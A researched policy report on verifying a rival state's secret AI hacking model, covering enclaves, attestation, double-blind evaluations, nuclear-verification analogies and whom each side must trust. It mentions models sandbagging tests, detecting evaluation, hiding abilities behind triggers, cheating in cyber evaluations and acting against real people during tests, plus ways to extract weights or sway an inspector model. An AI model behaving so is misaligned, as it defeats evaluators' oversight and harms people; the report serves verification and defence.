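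These results are encouraging for hospitals and banks but leave many questions unanswered for rival states. An automated tool decided which details counted as secret, so the tests missed leaks of anything the tool overlooked. Duddu and He also did not cover attacks on the hardware itself. A leak rate of 1 to 3 percent would be too high if the secret were an unpatched flaw and B could ask hundreds of questions.

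A and B could avoid most of the leakage by allowing the inspecting model to answer only "yes" or "no". B then learns at most one bit, however it words its question. But A supplies the records, and it could hide text in them that persuades the model to answer "yes". The attacks in the experiments tried to get secrets out of the model, so resistance to them is no evidence that the model would resist misleading text in the records.

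B would also want the inspector model to be trustworthy, and A would want proof that it had kept nothing it had read. Reading a document does not change a model's weights, so A needs the machine's working memory wiped, along with any logs. One known way to prove this is to fill the machine's entire memory with random data and then ask for it all back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns it all has no room left for anything else. The proof fails if the machine has memory that A doesn't know about. Amodo, a company that builds hardware for verification schemes, lists proofs of erasure in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* among the tools that some schemes will need, and is working on memory wipes itself.

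### Warheads behind an information barrier

Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem for decades. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, launchers and bombers, which inspectors and satellites can count. A treaty that limited warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning how it works.

A 1989 experiment showed how much a direct measurement can reveal. The Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to measure gamma rays from a real warhead in the Black Sea. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the resulting publications probably still contain the most precise public knowledge of how a real nuclear weapon is built.

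An information barrier is a machine that makes the sensitive measurement, analyses it internally and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no". Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, tells the story of the best-known attempt, the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked together from 1996 to 2002. They settled on three questions about a sealed container:

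1. Is there plutonium inside?
2. Is it weapons-grade?
3. Is there more than an agreed amount?

Their prototype was a large box that showed a green light for "yes" and a red light for "no", and shut down if anyone opened it. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, report that the threshold was 2 kilograms and that the builders demonstrated the machine in Sarov, Russia, in 2009 with several kilograms of plutonium. The initiative had ended in 2002, before the machine was finished, and neither government ever used it on weapons material under a treaty.

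The physics worked, but the parties had not settled who would inspect the box. If the IAEA supplied it, the Americans and Russians would test it for hidden recording devices by secret methods, and might refuse to give it back. The IAEA would then have to make sure nobody had rigged it to show green. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but lost the political will before they could do so.

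Other countries built barriers too. Britain and Norway practised on a mock bomb named Odin that contained no plutonium, and China completed its own barrier in 2011. American engineers built one from commercial parts, bought blind and picked at random so that a saboteur could not know which parts to tamper with. Yan and Glaser call hidden trapdoors and leaks a serious obstacle to adopting any of these barriers.

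### A measurement with no secret in it

Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a way to do without the barrier. Their method, published in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), compares a warhead with a reference that the inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. A neutron beam passes through the object and detectors behind it count what gets through. Normally the counts would form a picture of the warhead's insides, but the method cancels out the picture before anyone can see it:

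1. Both sides agree on the count that each detector would show with nothing in the way, say 1,000.
2. The host privately works out the count behind a genuine warhead. Where 400 neutrons would get through, it loads the detector with 600 counts in advance. It prepares one full set of detectors for the reference and one for the warhead under test.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which object.
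4. The beam runs through both objects. If both are genuine, every detector reads about $600+400=1{,}000$.

The inspectors see a flat image, identical to the one they would get with nothing in the beam. The random scatter reveals nothing either, because neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two such counts is also Poisson, here with a mean of 1,000. The inspectors could have made the same image themselves, so they learn only that the objects match.

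If a fake lets 550 neutrons through, the detector reads 1,150, far outside the normal scatter of about 32. The host could load 450 counts to match the fake, but half the time the inspectors will put that set behind the reference and see a mismatch. After five rounds with fresh choices, the chance of escaping detection is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3 percent. A host who is caught also exposes part of its design, because the image is no longer flat.

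In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in a laboratory at Princeton. Blocks of steel and aluminium stood in for the warhead. The detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that neutrons turn into bubbles, so there were no electronics to rig. The matching object gave uniform bubble counts, and three altered objects gave clear mismatches. A fourth, with one aluminium block in place of a steel one, gave a weaker mismatch, of a size that chance would produce about 1 time in 77. The team used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material.

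Research is still at the proof-of-principle stage. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built an information barrier from a few large, simple components, which are easier to inspect than a computer. Governments have made few agreements in which such work could be used. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, wrote in April that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons had lapsed without a successor.

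### Where a model differs from a warhead

A secret model is in one respect easier to protect than a warhead, whose secrets are compact. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that identifies plutonium warhead cores from 16 numbers. Weights take up terabytes, and at one bit per answer B would need eight trillion answers to extract a single terabyte. A narrow channel therefore protects the weights very well, but it protects A's other secrets less well, because a description of an unpatched flaw or a training trick may fit in a few lines.

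The zero-knowledge method also doesn't address B's question, because it only confirms that two objects are the same. That is enough for warheads, since the inspectors already know what the reference is. A hash can easily check whether two models are the same, but there is no reference model of known hacking ability that A's secret model ought to match. A sameness check becomes useful once B has accepted a test result, because it could show that A is still running the model B tested.

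Unlike a warhead, a model can behave differently because someone is measuring it. It can do badly on purpose, and its results depend on the software and budget its owner gives it. Plutonium behind a barrier either exceeds 2 kilograms or does not, but whether a model succeeds "at least 10 times in 20" depends on the networks it is tested on, the tokens it is allowed and luck.

Finally, warhead inspectors have little to hide. In the protocol that Philippe and colleagues tested, the inspectors work in full view of the host, and only the host prepares anything in private. If B's networks were classified, B could not work that way, because it would have to test A's model without letting A see the test.

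## Testing a model inside sealed hardware

State A and State B need a machine that neither can look into, and chip makers already sell something close to it. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to see inside. Cloud companies rent enclaves to customers who don't want the company reading their data.

An enclave is useful to B only if B can find out which program it is running. Otherwise B might be sending its secret networks to a program that copies them to A. Remote attestation solves this problem. The chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and B can check that statement remotely.

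### How a chip proves what it is running

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure for AI tests. Suppose that the machine stands in a neutral data centre and B checks it from home:

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it burns in secret numbers that no other chip has. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
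2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing control to it. The layers run from the firmware through the core of the operating system to the test program.
3. The software's authors publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file, which engineers call a reproducible build. B compiles it and learns which hashes an honest machine would report.
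4. B sends the enclave a fresh random number.
5. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, B's random number and the temporary public key.
6. B checks the signature, the random number and every hash. If everything matches, B encrypts its data with the temporary public key and sends it. If anything differs, B sends nothing.

The random number stops A from replaying an old, honest report after changing what the machine runs. The temporary key stops A from showing B a genuine report from one machine while collecting B's data on another, because only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt the data. Without reproducible builds, B would know that the software was the same as last time but not what it did.

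Chips usually combine the hashes into one running value,

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}\,\|\,h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the hash of layer $i$. A change to a single character in any layer changes every later value.

All this only identifies the software. An administrator who can log in from outside can still change the test program after the chip has signed the report. Enclaves for this purpose therefore run an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and the application can send out only the agreed result. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed source, so B has to trust the chip maker for those, but B can refuse a chip whose firmware is older than an agreed version.

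### Two owners and one enclave

Attestation was invented to protect one customer from one operator. To protect A and B from each other, both carry out all six steps, each with its own random number. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system in which the two sides then do the following:

1. A encrypts its weights for the enclave, and B encrypts its test program and test data.
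2. The enclave decrypts all three and computes a hash of each.
3. It runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which neither side's code can alter the hashes.
4. The chip signs a single statement covering the enclave's software $m$, the model $M$, the test program $C$, the test data $D$ and the result $R$:

$$\text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\;H(M),\;H(C),\;H(D),\;R\big).$$

5. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

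If A committed to its model and B to its 20 networks beforehand, each can now check that the other did not substitute something else. Neither side can later pass off the score as coming from a different model or test.

Both sides also have to approve the code, which is awkward when the code is secret too. The program that runs A's weights reveals the model's architecture, and B's test program may reveal how B thinks about attacks. Trask, Messing and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere. This keeps hidden code from leaking secrets but does much less to stop it from distorting the test, because a program built only from permitted arithmetic can still make a model give worse answers.

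Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off. A could not use this to repeat the test in secret, because nothing runs until both sides approve. The two states would still need a rule for counting interrupted runs.

### Three experiments

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the procedure with Anthropic and the UK institute, AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with public weights, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs large AI models. Each side first supplied a fake version of its asset so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real one.

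The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. People spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the computers and the rest reviewing and approving. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a sealed computation, but neither organisation had a real secret in it, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

Schnabl and colleagues measured costs a year later by running Llama 3.1 in Amazon enclaves without a GPU. They used the version with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

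| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and, based on the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU's. At 1.84 tokens a second, generating even a tenth of the 73.1 million tokens in GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy would take 46 days.

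The lower exam score comes mostly from compressing the model, since the same compressed model did about as badly outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions, so B would know which full model the compressed one came from. A compressed model that breaks into 10 networks is still good evidence about the full one. If it fails, the compression may be the cause, and A would have an excuse to test a weaker version of its model.

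GPU enclaves have since removed most of that overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluation of a company's secret model, in which the tester never sees the weights and the model's owner never sees the test. The evaluation used a small model from the previous year, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that studies how to audit AI, tested it with unused prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. The sealed enclave used an Intel processor and one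 H100.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues published no scores, so their evidence is about the procedure, not Gemini. They concluded that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

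They also list three departures from the ideal procedure. Google's code for running Gemini contained proprietary parts that the testers could not inspect or check against an approved list, and AVERI accepted this. The operating system's source code is open, but its builds include private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce the exact file. And Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

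Those compromises are reasonable for an audit between organisations that basically trust each other, but between A and B they would undo most of the protection. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the report, so a tester who suspected Google of cheating would have had to rely on Google to detect it.

AVERI's staff also saw more than a score, because they decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand. That does no harm when the answers are replies to prompts about hate speech. But the record of an intrusion test could reveal a flaw, so a program inside the enclave would have to do the grading.

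### A model spread over many chips

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The B200, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so three terabytes of weights would require 17 of them, before counting memory for the text the model is working on. Typical machines hold eight B200s, so testing A's model would take at least three machines, and B would want a valid report from every processor and GPU in them.

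Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how encryption affects speed on one machine with eight B200s, running each job with the enclave on and then off. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they assumed the enclave was secure rather than testing it.

| Job | Slowdown in the enclave |
|---|---|
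| 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, long answers | about 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | about 14% |
| Small model on one GPU, software not adapted to enclaves | 34–39% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs calculate at full speed inside the enclave, and the delays come from encrypted traffic. Each instruction that the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. With one model of 9 billion weights, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of writing, which added

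$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

to a step that otherwise took 4.5 ms. The remedy is to record the instructions once and replay them with a single command. In a simplified test, this cut the time for a step from 2.41 times the normal figure to 1.04 times.

GPUs that share the work on each layer also exchange encrypted data, which causes a slowdown that better software cannot remove. The slowdown is largest when a model reads a lot and writes little. An attacking agent tends to do that, reading long replies from its tools and writing short commands, so its slowdown may be nearer 14 percent than 3. If the price rises in proportion, an attack that costs $168 outside an enclave would cost about $27 more inside one.

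The slowdown from linking several machines is still unknown. GPUs normally send data straight to the network card, which passes it to GPUs in other machines. NVIDIA's enclave mode blocks that path, so the data has to go through both machines' CPUs over a much slower encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid describe this slowdown but do not measure it. A new hardware standard called TDISP would let a network card join the enclave, but the equipment they tested did not yet support it.

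Larger clusters could also reveal more about the model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal how the model works, even if nobody can read the messages.

### Letting testers see some of the inside

B may want more than the model's answers, as the investigators in Anthropic's auditing contest did. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals because the model may detect a test without its written reasoning showing this.

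Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a way to give testers some of this access inside an enclave, described in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). In the design, testers can copy out the model's activations, or change them during a run and watch how the answer changes. They can also see which of the model's specialised parts handle each token, and compute gradients, which measure how strongly each piece of the input affects the answer. A separate layer of software limits and records everything that leaves the enclave.

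Without that layer, activations could give away the weights. Suppose that one part of the model multiplies a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, by a table of weights $W$ to get $y=Wx$. A tester collects $d$ independent inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the matching outputs as $Y$, and computes

$$W = Y X^{-1}.$$

With $d=10{,}000$, a text of about 10,000 tokens could be enough to recover a table of 100 million weights, but the tester has to take all 100 million output numbers, about 200 megabytes, out of the hardware. A cap on how much data can leave therefore protects the weights well, though not a secret that fits in a few lines. At one megabyte a day, a tester would need about 8,000 years to extract three terabytes.

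*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar arrangement. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production use, but the layer that gives testers their measurements still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain has run part of such a system. It used vllm-lens, an AISI tool for reading activations, on GLM-5.1, a Z.ai model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

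The enclave made this work 33 to 38 percent slower, compared with 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave, traced almost all of the difference to the recording trick described above. The tool has to copy out activations at each layer, which a replayed recording doesn't allow, so it turns the recording off and the processor sends every instruction separately. Keeping the recording on for layers the tester isn't watching should recover some of the speed.

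Researchers who study a model's internals usually look at one result before deciding what to try next. Attestation identifies programs by hashing them before they run, so it cannot cover commands that a researcher has not yet chosen. *INTCC* (2026) therefore argues for keeping human interaction outside the part of the system that everyone has to trust. For A and B, B's researchers would probably have to choose from a menu of operations that A approved in advance, and they would miss anything the menu did not cover.

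### Sealing an attack on a network

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. All the sealed experiments so far have tested models this way. The MLCommons prompts on cyberattacks, for example, tested whether Gemini would give harmful answers, not whether it could break into anything. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests using the method for cybersecurity, but no model attempted an intrusion in the pilots.

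An intrusion test needs a target network of many machines and their operating systems, and A will not want that unknown software running beside its weights. The model can run in one enclave and the network in another, joined by an encrypted connection. Each enclave checks the other's attestation report before it sends anything. Only commands and replies pass between them, and A has to approve only the short program that relays them. Neither state can read the traffic, because both ends of the connection are sealed.

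Time is a bigger difficulty. Running a list of prompts takes minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and 20 such attacks in a row would take almost 13 days. An enclave destroys its memory key when it stops, so a power cut in the fourteenth hour would wipe out the attack. Saving encrypted copies during the attack would prevent this loss but would let A cheat. If the attack went wrong in the seventh hour, A could restore the copy from the sixth and let the model try again, repeating this until it succeeded. Schnabl and colleagues count such rollbacks among the attacks their system has to face. B would need a counter outside A's control that records every restart.

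Real attackers also use the internet to look up flaws and download tools, so AISI gave its test agents internet access. In August 2026, it reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the controls it introduced before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

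A sealed test would cut off the model's internet access completely, which is safer but makes the model look weaker than it would be in a real operation. State A could partly compensate by loading a large library of tools and documents in advance. Live monitoring is harder to arrange, because secrecy means neither state is allowed to watch. A monitoring program inside the enclave could stop a dangerous run, but both states would first have to agree on what it does.

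Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that attestation could help here, because if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But their procedure hashes each layer as it loads, so later changes in memory would go undetected unless another program kept measuring the software during the run.

Finally, secrecy hides mistakes in the test, such as the misconfigured router on Zero Energy. People normally find such mistakes by reading the record of the attack, but in a double-blind test nobody is allowed to read it. B could reduce the risk by first attacking its networks with a public model and studying those records. A's model might still succeed through a shortcut that the public model missed, and B would see only the score.

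### What a signed score covers

Suppose A and B solve these problems and the chip signs a score of 13 out of 20. If the hardware was not compromised, the model with that hash, using that agent software and token budget, broke into 13 of B's 20 networks. No hackers were secretly typing the commands, because the enclaves had no outside connection. A had not trained the model on the answers, because B kept the networks secret. A also did not run many batches and report only the best, because B approved every run. The score is much better evidence that a system can do at least this much than a win over a remote link in a competition. B still has to make sure the networks were hard enough for the score to be meaningful.

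The hash does not show where else A uses the model. Schnabl and colleagues partly address this by having an enclave load the model in ordinary use, check its hash against the tested model's, and attach to every reply a signed statement linking the reply to the score. A company could use this to prove to customers that they are talking to the model that passed an audit. But A's intelligence service is unlikely to run its operations on a system that produces such statements.

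If the chip signs a score of 3 out of 20, and A says its model can do no better, B has learned much less than it would from a high score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a secret test makes it harder for a developer to train a model to underperform on particular tasks. But A can train the model to fail at hacking in general without knowing the tasks.

B could ask to train the model further inside the enclave before testing it, since further training brought out hidden ability best in the sandbagging experiments. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can produce a signed report of this step. The system hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation, such as further training or testing, into the report together with the state of the GPU. B could then check that the retrained model came from the one A submitted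 and that the enclave had used B's training examples. The system slows common operations by less than 11 percent.

A low score after such training would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score without it. However, a secret trigger could still hide the ability, and the score would apply only to the model that A loaded.

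## Whom each side has to trust

A signed score persuades State B only if B trusts the company that made the chip. Every other way of testing State A's secret model also needs a trusted third party, meaning a person, organisation or device that both states rely on because they cannot rely on each other. In security engineering, calling a party "trusted" is a warning that it could break the arrangement by misbehaving. A dishonest tester could give B a false score, or pass A's weights to B and B's test networks to A.

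| Who tests A's model | What B must believe | What A must believe |
|---|---|---|
| A's own government institute | It would report a result its government disliked. | Very little |
| An institute in a neutral state | A has not pressured or infiltrated it, and its staff can catch a cheating state. | B's spies cannot get the weights out of it. |
| A joint team from A and B | B's experts can spot cheating in what A lets them see. | B's experts will take no secrets home. |
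| An international body | Staff from A and its allies will not bend the result. | Staff from B and its allies will not spy. |
| A private auditor | Neither A's fees nor the auditor's home government affects the findings. | The auditor's home government will not demand the weights. |
| A machine | Its maker has not helped A to forge results, and nobody has tampered with it. | Its maker has not given B a way to read the weights. |

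### How governments test models now

The UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI test AI models by agreement with the companies that develop them. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

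These agreements can give testers a lot of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that watch for misuse. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent and found an attack on it that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies accept the intrusion partly because the testers report the flaws they find, but A would expect B's testers to keep any flaws secret.

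AISI's tests this year show how much results depend on which version of a model the tester receives. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles in April but could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment. AISI then tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. It completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a report meant for a rival would need to include a hash of the weights to identify the version tested.

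AISI ran its December test on Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A system with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so Astra's true rate on that network is probably higher. AISI also publishes findings that reflect badly on its own testing, such as its July report that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

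CAISI has had less freedom to publish. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. US Senator Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep publishing, and praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models (Budd, 2026). CAISI has since published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the company attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

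President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise a licensing requirement.

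In practice the government has had more control than that suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models away from the public, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the testing framework it finalised in August. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter a great deal to AISI. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains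 that the framework also leaves out Chinese developers because it depends on their cooperation.

China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes responsibility as split among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police, the security services and the military, with no body clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025, is a network and does not test models itself, although some of its members do. If the American government wanted a Chinese test result, it would first have to work out whose result would count.

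### Believing the other side's agency

Suppose A's institute announces that A's secret model broke into 13 of 20 networks. B's belief should depend on how likely the institute was to announce this if it were false. If B starts out thinking the claim as likely as not, and the institute would always announce a real success, then the probability that the claim is true after the announcement is

$$\frac{1}{1+q},$$

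where $q$ is the chance that the institute would announce a success that never happened. If $q$ is 10 percent, B can be 91 percent sure. If the institute announces whatever its government wants, $q$ may be nearer 80 percent, and B is only 56 percent sure.

Several things could lower $q$. Other people can check some of an institute's work. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's tests, for example, and a false result would damage CAISI's reputation. An institute also writes for readers at home, and if AISI exaggerated what models can do, British companies would spend money on defences they did not need. Reports that go against a government's interest are more credible, so a British finding that a Chinese model was ahead would be more persuasive than a finding that it was behind.

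None of this helps much with a secret model, because outsiders cannot repeat the test. A state can also keep an institute honest for years and then use its reputation to support one important lie. The institute may not be free to resist. According to Asia Society, the White House removed a new head of CAISI four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The tests are also becoming secret. Classifying the benchmark avoids publishing a threshold that could reveal something about US cyber operations, but it also prevents a rival from examining the benchmark.

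Such a report still has some use. If A's institute publishes detailed methods and commits to the model's hash, a defector or a later inspection could expose a lie. B should treat the report as A's own statement, though one that is riskier to fake.

### Neutral states, joint teams and international bodies

A neutral state has no obvious reason to favour either side, but it has to be neutral in secret as well as in public. For decades Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments that trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 2020 the Washington Post and European broadcasters revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged many of its machines. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has shown that a small state can take part in a sealed test, but it was testing a company's model with the company's help. To catch a state that cheats, a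 neutral state's institute would need staff as skilled as A's, and B would have to believe that A had not recruited any of them.

With a joint team, B does not need to trust outsiders, because its own experts are in the room. But A could lose secrets, because B's experts would remember what they saw. Similarly, the American scientists who measured a Soviet warhead in 1989 came away with details of its design. Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers have argued that proper safety assessment requires access to the systems, and that people in Washington can easily read this as a demand for American technology. A joint team is more practical if its members guard a sealed machine and never see the weights or the records.

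An international body would have staff from many countries, some of whom might report to their own intelligence services. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. No international body yet has authority to test states' secret models. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but China was not among the network's founding members. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. A test result from either organization would mainly reassure states that already trusted it.

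### Private auditors

AVERI, the non-profit that took part in the Gemini pilot, wants independent auditing of AI companies to become normal. It has proposed four "AI assurance levels", which show how much confidence an audit deserves. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, an education company, describes them this way:

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
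| 1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information |
| 2 | Months | More internal information, including interviews with staff |
| 3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| 4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information |

AVERI recommends that the leading developers get level 1 audits immediately and level 2 audits within a year. Level 2 should catch negligence, gaps between a company's policies and its behaviour, and selective reporting of good results. Only level 4 is meant to detect deliberate deception.

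B mainly worries about deception, so it would want a level 4 audit, but A would then have to give the auditor access to all its internal information for years. In a level 2 audit, the auditor would ask for records and interviews, and an intelligence service could prepare for both. Even if A agreed to a level 3 audit, it could take years, and cyber ability is changing much faster. The levels are more useful to a government checking whether its own companies are telling the truth, because it can punish them for lying.

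B would also want to know who pays the auditor and which government can give it orders. An American firm that audits an American model for a Chinese audience has much the same problem as CAISI.

### The chip maker as a third party

When a model is tested inside a secure enclave, a machine takes the place of human testers, but both sides still have to trust the machine's manufacturer. Every later check depends on the manufacturer's honesty and its keys, which together are called the root of trust. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, the leading makers of enclaves for AI work, are American. OpenMined's 2024 pilot and Google's test of Gemini both used American chips, and each combined one company's processor with another's GPU. A suspicious rival would have had to trust both manufacturers, because either could have spoiled the result.

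A customer who rents an enclave from a cloud company assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not work together against them. That is usually reasonable, because they are separate businesses and a chip maker caught helping one customer spy on another would lose many more. The assumption is much weaker when A runs the machine and the chip maker is subject to A's laws. The maker could certify a key that is not inside any chip, and A could use that key to sign any score it liked. B's checks would all succeed, because B cannot tell that certificate from a genuine one.

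How much this matters depends on which states are involved:

- **An American model and a Chinese audience.** China would have to believe that Intel and NVIDIA would refuse a secret request from Washington. It already has doubts. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied.
- **A Chinese model and an American audience.** The United States could believe the signature, but China would have to worry that the enclave would leak its weights to Washington.
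- **Two states that are both foreign to the chip maker.** India and Pakistan, for example, might accept an American chip as a real third party if neither thought that Washington was helping the other.

A chip maker has strong reasons to refuse to cheat. It could lose much of its foreign business after a single confirmed forgery, and its engineers might reveal the cheating. But no published case shows how a chip maker would respond to a demand like this from its own government, and B's security would depend on that response.

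### Physical attacks on enclaves

Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to break its protections without the chip maker's help. In December 2024 researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and other universities showed that such a person could defeat the attestation of AMD's enclaves, and AMD released a firmware fix. In autumn 2025 university teams in Europe and the United States announced three more physical attacks that together affected enclaves from Intel and AMD. The third, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published in October, worked on recent server processors and also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs.

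Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying their enclaves are not designed to withstand someone with physical access. NVIDIA said that physical security around the machines reduces the risk. Those answers are reasonable for a company renting space in a guarded data centre, where the main danger is malicious software. Between rival states, however, whoever holds the machine is the most likely to cheat. B would have little reason to trust the attestation if A kept the test machine in its own building, and A would have to assume that its weights might leak if B kept it.

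The simplest arrangement is for both states to guard the machine. Twenty attacks on a network like Zero Energy would take days rather than months, even if run one after another, so guards from both states could watch the locked room throughout. But they could not rule out that somebody had tampered with the chips beforehand.

### Chips from several makers

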